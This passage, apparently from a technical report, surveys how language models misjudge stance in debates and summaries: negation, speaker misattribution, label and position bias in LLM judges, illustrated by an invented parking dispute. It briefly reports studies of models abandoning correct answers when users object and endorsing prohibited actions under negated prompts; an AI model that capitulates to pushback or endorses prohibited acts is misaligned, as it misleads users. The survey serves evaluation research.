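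Studies of social media conversations disagree about the effect of length. In *C-MTCSD* (2025), which covers Chinese conversations, performance fell consistently as conversations got deeper. Most models in *MT2-CSD* also did worse, although the researchers' own system held up well. But Ding and colleagues found that most methods did best on Weibo conversations with six or more turns, while more participants made the task harder for every model they tested. None of these results directly tests the error formula, because the comparisons count messages rather than attacks, and a long thread in which everyone agrees contains no reversals to track.

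### Classifying support and attack

A judge that works link by link depends on classifying each link correctly. In March 2026, Pietroń and colleagues tested ten models, from a very small Llama to GPT-5.2, on a related task: deciding whether an argument supports or opposes a thesis. They used two collections. UKP has about 25,000 sentences on eight topics, such as abortion and nuclear energy, labeled "for", "against" or "no argument". Args.me, as they used it, has about 48,000 arguments from debate websites, each paired with a thesis and labeled only "for" or "against". They tested the larger models on samples of 2,000 items per topic or website.

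The researchers wrote four prompts, which differed in length and in whether the model had to answer with a word or a letter. They combined the four answers by majority vote and broke ties using the model's stated certainty.

| Model | UKP, average prompt | UKP, vote | Args.me, average prompt | Args.me, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 80.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.2% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
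| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.9% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 71.4% | 69.6% | 73.2% |

Args.me has no neutral label, so whenever GPT-5.2 mislabels an argument there, it picks the opposite side. It did this for about 8% of the arguments. On UKP, the models' most common error was to find an argument in a sentence labeled as having none. The researchers asked only the Llama models to reason step by step, with mixed results. Doing so raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on UKP to 75.3% but lowered it on Args.me to 75.8%.

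Pietroń and colleagues then sorted the UKP errors of GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's output.

| Pattern | Approximate number of errors |
|---|---|
| Contrast or concession ("but", "although") | 6,876 |
| Facts or statistics taken as neutral information | 2,030 |
| Counterfactual or ironic reasoning | 1,392 |
| Words that mark an inference ("because", "since") | 1,291 |
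| Implicit criticism | 813 |
| Unclear "this", "that" or "it", with the side fully reversed | 433 |
| Several negations in one sentence | 154 |

These counts are not error rates. Words like "but" are common in arguments, so many errors would involve them even if models handled them well. In about 63% of the errors in the first row, a model assigned a neutral sentence to a side rather than mistaking support for opposition or the reverse.

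The researchers' own examples show how easily people lose track of the target. In one, a speaker strongly supports the Second Amendment, the US constitutional right to bear arms, but wants to keep guns out of the wrong hands. In another, a speaker argues that shooting back during a mass shooting makes things worse. Both speakers seem to favor tighter limits on guns, but the paper codes one as "against" and the other as "for" in the same debate, so at least one code is probably wrong.

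To see how much such problems affect the scores, an annotator reexamined all 442 sentences about abortion where GPT-5.2 disagreed with the original labels under one prompt. The annotator sided with GPT-5.2 on 87 and judged the other 355 to be real mistakes. Correcting those 87 labels would raise the model's accuracy on this topic from about 78% to 82%. But the annotator did not check the sentences where the model and the labels agreed, and some of those labels may also be wrong.

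The errors also tended to favor one side within a topic. When gpt-oss-120b mistook a neutral sentence about the death penalty for an argument, it labeled the sentence as opposed two-thirds of the time. A model with this tendency would make related mistakes throughout a debate, but the formula assumes that mistakes are independent.

### Negation

Words like "not" can mislead a judge in both directions. *STANCY* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) trained BERT to decide whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, and the model reached a macro-F1 of 80, compared with 91 for people. One claim was that college education is worth it. The model failed to recognize opposition in the statement that many graduates have jobs that do not require a degree. Another claim was that chess must be at the Olympics, and a supporting statement said that chess is currently not an Olympic sport but should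 be. A judge that treated "not" as a sign of opposition would get the first statement right and the second wrong, while a judge that ignored the word might do the reverse.

Other words can reverse which side an argument supports without grammatical negation. Popat and colleagues point out that an argument for spending money "elsewhere" opposes free museums but supports cutting farm subsidies. The target can also contain a negation, especially when it is a full claim. Full claims were the harder kind of target in the Weibo test by Li and colleagues.

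Negation is especially confusing when it combines with an attack on an inference. In one of Pietroń and colleagues' examples, a writer says that lower murder rates in places without the death penalty are not evidence that deterrence has failed. The researchers label this an argument against the death penalty and mark a model wrong for answering "no argument". But the sentence answers an objection to the death penalty, so under the sign rule it counts in favor. "No argument" is also defensible because the sentence only rejects an inference, which leaves "against" as the hardest of the three labels to justify.

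Current models still have trouble with negated questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models ordinary questions, such as what the capital of Spain is, and then negated versions, such as what is *not* the capital of Spain. After answering a question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated version 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. The six open models in the study repeated their answers more often when they were more confident in them.

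These failures do not necessarily lead to misread stances. Claude Sonnet 5 put only 3.9% of the Weibo messages on the wrong side. People seldom ask what is not the capital of a country, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. In a debate, the surrounding argument usually gives more clues about the speaker's side.

Other work suggests that a model can detect a negation and still give the wrong answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, had six small open models complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a…" by choosing between two words. The models were right 92% to 97% of the time without the negation, but only 45% to 58% with it. Adding "not" moved their preferences in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often not far enough to overcome the usual association between the words. Accuracy on negated sentences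 rose to between 64% and 69% when the researchers disabled attention (the mechanism that moves information between words) in the models' later layers. They picked the best layer at which to start disabling it for each model after seeing the results, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

The form of a negation matters too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation appears as a prefix or as the word "not". It also describes a 2026 study by Elkins and Chun, in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

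Search tools have a similar weakness, which matters if a judge uses them to find rebuttals. Many rely on embedding models, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts end up close together. An argument for a claim and an argument against it share much of their vocabulary, so they can end up close together too. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) reports that 39.7% of the results from one such model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, were on the right topic but the wrong side. Further training cut this to 2%. On another set of arguments, however, it raised the share of results that had the requested stance but were about a different claim from 5.6% to 12.9%.

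One way to catch misreadings is to negate a statement and see whether the model's answer changes sides. *Tribrid* (Yang and Urbani, 2021) describes a BERT-based system that does this by adding "not" or swapping in a word of opposite meaning. When the system discarded the 39% of cases it was least confident about, its F1 score on the rest was 87.4. Discarding more raised the score to 91.3, about the same as people's score on the full set, but the remaining cases were probably easier. The check can also raise false alarms. If "not" is removed from the statement about Olympic chess, "but it should be" no longer makes sense, so a model's answer to the altered version is poor evidence of whether it understood the original.

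### Building an argument graph first

A developer can have a model extract the links between arguments and then calculate by rule which side a message supports, instead of asking the model directly. In the framework from *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, for example, one language model marks the arguments in a debate. Another identifies the speakers and estimates how likely each argument is to attack, support or be unrelated to each earlier one. The system records an attack or a support only if that option is more probable than the other two combined.

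The framework then calculates each argument's strength, on a scale from 0 to 1. This goes further than the sign rule, which gives only a direction. Each argument starts with an initial strength. In the method used in the paper's examples, here simplified by treating every link as equally strong, the calculation is

balance = total strength of supporters − total strength of attackers

E = balance² / (1 + balance²)

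If the balance is negative or zero, the new strength is (1 − E) × initial strength. If it is positive, the new strength is E + (1 − E) × initial strength.

Suppose the closure, Karl's parking complaint, Nora's library point and Karl's news about June all start at 0.5. Nothing attacks the news, so it stays at 0.5 and lowers the library point to 0.4. The weakened library point lowers the parking complaint to 0.431, and the complaint lowers the closure to 0.422. Without the news about June, the closure would be at 0.431. The news therefore counts against the closure, as the sign rule predicts, but after three links it lowers the closure by only 0.009.

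The paper tests link extraction on ten invented debates, using the small model Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers had no correct labels for the links, so they counted implausible ones. When they asked the model to classify the links directly, 14.9% of the supports it found were for an opponent's argument. With the probabilities, that share fell to 1.1%, and the share of attacks that speakers made on their own arguments fell from nearly 18% to 7.2%. These drops don't prove that the links are more accurate, because people do sometimes concede an opponent's point. The model was also given the speaker of each argument, so it may have treated opponents as always disagreeing. The researchers call the method a heuristic, not a final solution.

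A program that calculates by rule never miscounts the reversals in a chain. It also shows every link, so a person can correct a wrong one and recalculate. But the program relies on the links the model gives it, so if the model takes sarcasm literally, attaches a reply to the wrong message or misses a negation, the program will calculate the wrong result without warning. The framework also links only whole arguments, so it cannot record Tom's objection as an attack on Karl's reasoning. And it allows only one relation between any two arguments, so it has to split a message that concedes a point and then rebuts it.

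A wrong link near the top of a tree puts the most messages on the wrong side. Suppose 12 replies follow from Nora's point about the library, and the model wrongly records her point as supporting Karl's complaint. The sign rule will then put all 13 messages on the wrong side, even if the model reads every later link correctly. Someone with time to check only a few links should start with those closest to the main claim.

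## Keeping track of speakers when summarizing a dispute

A summary of the Mill Street dispute might report that Karl said the car park behind the library is half empty on Saturdays, when in fact Nora said it. Crediting a statement to the wrong person is called speaker misattribution. If the two people are on opposite sides, the error also moves an argument from one side to the other. Crediting Nora's point to Priya, who backed it up, would leave the number of arguments on each side unchanged.

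A model that labels one message at a time can read the writer's name at the top. A summarizer has to track who said what over many turns while it condenses, merges and rewords the messages. Suppose a model summarizes the transcript of a town council meeting about the closure, where Karl tells Nora, "You said you'd sell your car if this passed, and I'll believe it when I see it." The summarizer has to replace each "you" and "I" with the right name. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) gives a real example of this going wrong. The second speaker says, "Please call me or send e-mail," but in the summary the first speaker tells the second to call or email.

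Interruptions can also put one speaker's words under another's name. Nora begins, "The shops will lose", Karl breaks in with "half their customers", and Nora finishes, "a few parking spaces." If the transcript joins the first two pieces under Nora's name, she appears to predict what Karl fears. Later Karl says, "So people will happily carry their shopping back from the library." He is restating Nora's view to attack it, but he doesn't attribute it to her, so a summarizer could report it as his own. The wording is little help in working out who made a claim, because both speakers keep talking about shops, parking and Saturdays.

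### How models connect names to facts

Researchers have studied how language models keep track of what belongs to what, though with much simpler material than a dispute. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) give the example of a text mentioning a green square and a blue circle. They found that a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, contain a kind of tag called a binding ID. The square and the color green share one tag, and the circle and the color blue share another. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model they examined from the Pythia and LLaMA families.

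The tags seem to depend on order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) used sentences that put coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. The researchers found a small part of the activations that mainly encodes the order in which the boxes and their contents appear. When they edited it, the models tended to match a box with the contents of a different one. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a similar test with two pairs. The researchers subtract the first pair's tag at the point where the model reads the question, add the second pair's, and check whether the model gives the second pair's answer.

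In these examples, each thing has one property, which the text states plainly. In a dispute, Karl makes many claims, Nora repeats some of them to reject them, and both may agree on others. The experiments don't show whether the same tags connect speakers to arguments, or whether tag failures cause misattribution. If models rely on order in disputes, interruptions would probably cause errors, but that is a guess.

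### Why standard scores miss the error

Developers often score a summary automatically by comparing it with the original text. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning, so it can give some credit for synonyms. Neither metric measures whether the summary attributes each statement to the right speaker.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene illustrate the problem with a toy debate in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025). John strongly supports a proposal to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste of money, and Ringo wants to spend the money on pastries. The researchers scored four summaries of this debate, first with the two standard measures and then with their own method, which applies BERTScore to each speaker separately.

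| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Faithful but reworded | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both standard measures rank the reworded summary last, although it is accurate. A developer who used them to choose a summarizer could pick one that copies phrases but attributes them to the wrong people.

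To score speakers separately, a second model reads only the summary and uses it to reconstruct one speaker's issues, position, arguments and proposals. BERTScore then compares this reconstruction with what the speaker actually said. If the summary attributes Paul's view to John, the reconstruction of Paul's speech will be wrong. Three experts checked 30 reconstructions and judged 96% of them accurate, so the second model seems to add few errors.

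The new method ranks the four summaries better, but the reworded one beats the swapped one by only 0.06. It also penalizes omission more than reversal. A speaker missing from the summary scores zero. If Ringo scores about 0.77 in the swapped summary, which is the average speaker's score in the faithful one, then John and Paul must score about 0.37 each for the average to be 0.50. The two faulty summaries get nearly the same total only because one misrepresents two people and the other omits one. In a dispute, a summary that puts Paul on the wrong side may well be worse for readers than one that doesn't mention him.

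### Who gets left out of parliamentary summaries

Cunningham and colleagues applied their method to 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches. They chose this period because the Parliament later stopped publishing translations of its transcripts. Five models wrote 2,000 summaries: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

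How well a summary represented a speaker depended heavily on when they spoke. The Claude models favored early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored late ones and left out many in the middle. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce this bias.

Breaking the task into steps helped more. In the version with the most steps, the model first summarizes each speech under fixed headings. It then combines all the positions into one text, all the arguments into another, and does the same for issues and proposals, before it writes the final summary from these four texts. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores for each model and method. For Claude Sonnet 4 working in a single step, the expected score of a speaker is

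score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −0.174 − 4.410x + 3.311x²

and x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end). The table gives the scores that the published curves imply.

| Model | Single step: start / middle / end | Several steps: start / middle / end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
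| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

The extra steps made models treat speakers more evenly, partly by representing some of the favored ones less well. With Claude Haiku 4.5, representation worsened for speakers at the start by more than it improved for those in the middle. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since GPT-5 represented speakers in the middle better in a single step than any of the other models did with the extra steps.

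In a dispute, such a bias can affect one side more than the other. If opponents of the closure all speak in the middle of the meeting, the summary may include few of their arguments, even if the model misreads none of them.

Speakers of languages with less text online, measured by the number of Wikipedia articles, also fared worse, even when the model worked from an official English translation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the translations may have lost information. But their scoring compares an English reconstruction with the original speech, using a multilingual model that they acknowledge is weaker in these languages, so some of the gap may come from the scoring.

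The Claude models represented left-of-center parties better than other parties, and so did Phi-4 when it worked in steps. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this mainly to omission rather than misrepresentation. They split the score into recall, the share of a speech that reached the summary, and precision, the share of what the summary attributes to a speaker that the speech supports. The favored parties did better on recall.

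The evidence that no party was misrepresented more than another is weaker, because the researchers gave a precision of 1 to anyone the summary left out. Suppose a summarizer leaves out 10% of one party's speakers and 40% of another's, and everyone it includes gets a precision of 0.6. The first party averages 0.64 and the second 0.76, so the party with more missing speakers appears to be reported more accurately. BERTScore may also score reversed positions too highly in long speeches, where a claim and its denial share most of their words. The study is good evidence about who gets left out, but it doesn't measure how often a summary puts a speaker on the wrong side.

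### Errors in summaries of conversations

Human checkers can find errors that such scores miss. In 2024, Ferracane and colleagues had two linguists compare summaries of short everyday conversations with the originals. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained something that the conversation contradicted or did not support, whereas earlier research found a rate below 5% for GPT-3's news summaries.

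The kind of error had also changed since older models. Referential errors are those in which a summary gets wrong who or what a statement is about, or who made it. In summaries by BART, an older model trained for the task, 95% of these errors came from misunderstanding what a pronoun or noun referred to, and 5% were misattributions, which credit something to the wrong person. For GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca, taken together, 58% were misattributions. These percentages are shares of referential errors, not of all summaries.

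A summary can also name the right speaker but reverse her view. In another example, two people discuss the singer Fergie's performance of the American national anthem. Alyssa says the best part is that Fergie "acts like she nailed it." The summary reports that Alyssa likes the performance.

Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) sorted errors more finely in *DIAL-SUMMER*. Trained annotators marked ten types of error in Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. The table gives an invented Mill Street example of each type. Its last two columns give two models' balanced accuracy at detecting that type in the study's summaries. Guessing would score about 50%.

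| Error | Example in a summary of the Mill Street dispute | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | Nora mentions the car park before Karl complains about parking | 78.4% | 73.4% |
| Missed turn | Karl's news about June is missing | 82.9% | 60.3% |
| Speaker misattribution | Karl points out that the car park is half empty | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Speaker identity bias | Karl is "an elderly resident" | not tested | not tested |
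| Viewpoint distortion | The car park will shut in June, stated as fact | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Wrong linking | The shops, not the car park, are half empty on Saturdays | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Changed meaning | Karl asks whether the closure will hurt the shops | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Extrinsic conversation | Nora adds that the air will be cleaner | 62.8% | 64.7% |
| Extrinsic context | Karl objects because he dislikes walking | 72.9% | 73.2% |
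| Missed conversation | The summary omits that the car park is two minutes away | not tested | not tested |

About 30% of the summaries missed a turn, and 21% presented a speaker's claim as fact. No summary made assumptions about a speaker's identity, probably because the speakers were called only "Human" and "Assistant". Under the strictest standard, which counts any missing detail, 73% of the summaries were incomplete.

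Most of the other types each appeared in roughly 15% to 30% of the summaries. At most 24% of the summaries attributed something to the wrong speaker, because that figure covers all made-up or distorted elements at the level of speakers and turns, including wrong turn sequences. Even a somewhat lower rate would be high for such easy material, since there were only two speakers, who took turns, with one asking for help and the other giving it. A dispute among several residents offers more chances to mix people up. The summarizer was far from the best model available in 2026, so the rate may not hold for newer ones.

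The detection scores suggest that a second model can't reliably check summaries for errors. If 20 of 100 summaries contained a misattribution, and a checker were right 73% of the time on both the faulty summaries and the other 80, it would catch about 15 of the faulty ones and raise about 22 false alarms. Models were close to chance at detecting changed meaning, where a summary turns a question into a statement or exaggerates what someone said. Either change can alter a speaker's stance.

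### Court rulings and news reports

A court's written decision includes the views of several speakers, since it covers what each party argued, what lower courts decided and sometimes what dissenting judges thought. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a dissent and a controlling statute support different kinds of claims, so a real citation does not make a legal statement reliable.

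Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested AI research tools for lawyers and found several errors about who had said what. Westlaw's tool stated that a federal court had recognized a section of the US Code as unconstitutional, when the defendant had argued this and the court had rejected the argument. The tool also reported that a court had recognized users' full intellectual property rights in content they made in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's developer.

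The first of these errors completely reverses the sides by presenting a ruling against the argument as a ruling for it. A lawyer who relied on it would cite a case that helps the other side.

The study does not show how often this happens. Its overall figures cover all false or misleading content, which appeared in a third of answers from Westlaw's tool and more than one in six from each of two others. The researchers ran the tests in spring 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products have since changed.

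News assistants have to distinguish reporters' words from those of the people they quote. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, the BBC and other public broadcasters in 18 countries had journalists rate answers to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. This figure includes invented or altered words as well as words credited to the wrong person, so it is not a rate of misattribution alone. The journalists also rated whether answers distinguished opinion from fact and attributed opinions correctly, and they found significant problems with this in 6% of all answers.

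In one example from the EBU and BBC, ChatGPT said President Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". The cited article correctly attributed the words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. The misattributed statement still supported the deal, but it appeared to have a president's authority.

Gemini made a different mistake when asked whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. It listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics who argue that his reforms have undermined democratic institutions. SVT objected that this wrongly presented the company itself as a critic. Copilot instead removed the speaker when it took a politician's praise of NATO from an interview and stated it as fact. A model later weighing the arguments for and against NATO could not identify this one as coming from a supporter.

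These answers came from the assistants' free versions in May and June 2025. In the BBC's ratings, the share of answers with significant problems separating fact from opinion had already fallen from 12% to 3% in about six months.

### Correcting speaker labels during a meeting

When a summary is based on speech, the names may be wrong before summarizing begins. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded design meeting in which someone asked whether embossing a logo would cost money and three colleagues quickly responded. The software merged the question and replies into one passage and credited all of it to one of those colleagues, who then seemed to be the one worried about the cost.

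He and colleagues built a system that shows participants a short running summary and lets them object, for instance by saying that Rosa, not Sara, mentioned a risk. The system relabels the passage and keeps it as a new sample of Rosa's voice. It also splits passages that seem to contain several voices. A correction has to cover only what that speaker said, because relabeling a whole discussion, such as one about a logo, would credit the first speaker with everyone else's replies.

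On 16 recorded meetings, the share of speech credited to the wrong person fell from 22.1% to 10.4%. Splitting passages reduced it to 17.3% without human help. Adding corrections without the new voice samples left it at 17.7%, so most of the further gain came from using the corrected passages as voice samples to recognize speakers later.

GPT-4o stood in for the participants in this test and had access to the correct transcript. In a check on other meetings, about 79% of its corrections were right. The researchers also excluded moments when people talked over each other, which are especially likely to cause confusion in a heated dispute. They tried a simpler prototype themselves in three sessions, where giving 13 corrections took nearly 8% of the time.

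Correct speaker labels don't guarantee a correct summary. He and colleagues note that even strong models sometimes make subtle mistakes when they summarize an accurate transcript. According to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a summarizer can also sometimes compensate for wrong labels. In a dispute, it might do so by reassigning statements that don't fit the speaker's other views, but it could then also attribute a genuine concession to the other side.

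### Linking claims to turns and asking the parties

A summarizer can also attach a short quotation and a turn number to each claim it reports. A simple program can then check that the words occur in that turn and that the speaker's name matches. This would catch the summary that credits Karl with Nora's remark about the car park, and invented quotations like some of those in the news study. A link to a whole article or transcript is less useful, as the Svyrydenko example shows, because readers have to find the passage themselves.

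The check would not catch a misread quotation. Karl's turn does contain the sentence "So people will happily carry their shopping back from the library", so the program would approve a summary that mistook it for his opinion. It would also approve a summary that took a sarcastic remark literally. It can't detect omissions unless it lists the turns that the summary never cites.

Another remedy is to ask each party whether the summary states its case correctly, since Karl would notice the mistake at once. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which resolves disputes outside the courts, does this in a service described on its page *AI Arbitrator*. The service handles two-party construction and commercial cases that rely on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it.

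*The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes a process in which each party submits its claims, arguments and evidence. The AI summarizes them, and the party confirms or edits the summary. The AI then summarizes the whole case, including both parties' positions, and the parties can comment on these summaries for the human arbitrator. The stated purpose is to give the arbitrator a clearer record.

The parties check only the summaries. They don't see the AI's later analysis of the key issues or its draft decision, so if the analysis credits one party's argument to the other, only the human arbitrator can catch it. The arbitrator reviews and edits both texts, with the confirmed summaries available for comparison, and makes the final decision. The AAA reports that cases finish 20% to 25% faster, but its descriptions include no figures on how often parties correct a summary or how often errors go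 uncorrected.

Asking a participant to confirm a summary works best for catching mistakes that hurt that participant. Nora has a strong reason to object if the summary credits her best point to Karl, but less reason if it credits her with one of Priya's. She may also be tempted to improve her argument while correcting it. If both sides can comment on the same summary, as the AAA allows with its case summaries, someone has a motive to point out errors that favor either side. The original messages should also stay attached to the edited summary, so that a judge can tell a correction from a new argument.

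A public meeting is harder, because there may be dozens of speakers and some will not appear in the summary. The reconstruction method from the parliamentary study could help. A model would extract what the summary reports about each resident and send it to that person, with a blank entry for anyone left out. People could then check a few lines about themselves without reading the whole summary.

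## How a judge turns its reading into a verdict

Suppose a judge reads the Mill Street exchange correctly. It identifies Nora's remark about bread as sarcasm, attributes the point about the library car park to her, and recognizes that Karl's news about June answers that point. If the question is whose point about parking went unanswered, the judge still has to pick Karl, write the name or letter that stands for him, and usually give a reason. A program then reads the answer and stores the result. An error at any of these steps can make Nora the winner.

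### Errors in recording the verdict

Some errors occur after the judge has graded an answer, when a program reads the grade. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested whether two small models would abandon correct trivia answers when a user objected. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers as "CORRECT", "INCORRECT", "RETRACTED" or "UNCLEAR". In the first graded run, the program that read these grades looked for "CORRECT" first, and because "INCORRECT" contains that word, it recorded every answer graded "INCORRECT" as correct. It reported 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones.

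The researchers noticed the error because the totals showed the model getting every trivia question right, which a model that small does not do, and because they had read wrong answers in the transcripts. They changed the program to match whole words and look for "INCORRECT" first. A program that records verdicts on disputes could make the same error with the labels "supported" and "unsupported", since the second contains the first.

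Searching the answers themselves for a key word is also risky. "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains "Mars", so a program looking for the correct answer, Mars, would accept it. Compared with Claude's grades, this kind of search underestimated by about 18 and 24 percentage points how often the two models abandoned correct answers.

A developer can check for impossible totals and run the program on a few verdicts whose meaning is obvious. Checking totals won't catch an error that leaves them plausible. For example, if each side should win half of the debates in a test, a program that swapped the two sides would get every verdict wrong but still report the expected even split.

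### Labels with a meaning of their own

Typed decision models such as Jev avoid this problem because they write no text and only return a probability for each option on a fixed list. But each option has a name and a definition, and the model may match the message to the name instead of the definition. Suppose the council's form defines "yes" as "this message opposes the closure" and "no" as "this message supports it". Karl opposes the closure, so the right answer is "yes", but the model may favor "no" because it is the more natural word for an opponent.

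Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* with two-way decisions, such as whether to escalate a customer's complaint. They asked each question twice and swapped the definitions of the two names the second time. A model that follows the definitions has to switch names to keep the same decision. The table shows how often three models changed their decision instead.

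| Names of the options | Laya | Open-Jev | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 76.9% | 19.5% | 32.5% |
| true / false | 49.7% | 47.8% | 31.9% |
| 0 / 1 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| A / B | 6.0% | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Laya and Jev answered 1,200 questions. Open-Jev answered those and another 600 whose definitions began with "yes" or "no". When the definitions of "yes" and "no" were swapped, Laya's balanced accuracy fell from 87.2% to 28.4%. Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral names usually helped, but Open-Jev changed more decisions with A and B than with "yes" and "no".

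*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) traced the effect to how the software writes the request. Laya's input contains each option's name followed by its definition. The input of VON, another open model, contains only the definitions, so renaming the options doesn't affect it. When the researchers removed the names from Laya's input, renaming stopped affecting Laya too. When they added names to VON's input, its accuracy fell from 85% to 23% in a test where the names contradicted the definitions. The effect also appeared in ordinary language models that chose an answer by comparing the probabilities of the options.

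A developer can check for label confusion by asking the same question twice, changing the names of the sides but keeping their definitions the same. The model's confidence can't replace this check, because Azizi and colleagues found that it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones when the names and definitions conflicted.

Renaming the sides cannot reveal whether a judge prefers one side of the question itself. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 still favored the side arguing for the motion after the researchers shuffled both labels and positions. Rewording the motion so that its former opponents argue for it might reveal such a preference. A judge that misreads an argument will also pass the renaming test if it makes the same mistake before and after the names change.

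### The order of presentation

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave judges 439 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and then swapped the two answers. Some judges change their verdict even when they see exactly the same request again, so the researchers subtracted those changes:

order effect = share of verdicts changed by a swap − share changed by a plain repeat

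About 9% of Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts changed on a plain repeat, so a swap test without the subtraction would make it look more sensitive to order than it is. For five general-purpose models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the order effect was at most 6 verdicts in 100. For the two judges from 2024, it was 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. All eight typed decision models showed the bias, although every judge was instructed to ignore the order. The effect was 8 for Jev and 24 for Tev1, the worst of the eight.

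Judges' verdicts are less stable in close disputes. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult comparisons, in which one model had written all the answers. Across most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, which covered other cues as well as order, typed models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9.

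The favored position differs between models. According to *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second answer in 794 of the 795 cases where its verdict clearly followed position. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna Decisions always gave the same answer to an identical request, but reversing the order of the options changed 12% to 23% of its answers. Order also affects people: in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

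The usual check for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the two sides. If the verdicts differ, many developers record a tie, which makes a judge swayed by position look like one that found the sides equal. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes the order effect, but it changed the typed models' accuracy by only −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points.

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested three small Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 534 pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 31% to 50% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Among the pairs whose verdict stayed the same, the judges were wrong 31% to 40% of the time. A judge that takes Nora's sarcasm literally will probably do so in either order.

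The check is also harder to apply to a conversation than to two separate answers. If Karl's message about June came first, it would have nothing to reply to. A developer could swap the order of two closing statements or rerun the debate with the other side going first, but a new debate may contain different arguments.

### Taking a side when the evidence conflicts

Suppose the council instead asks whether shoppers will find parking near Mill Street after the closure. Judging from the exchange, they will until June but may not afterwards. A judge that can answer only "yes" or "no" has to leave out part of that answer.

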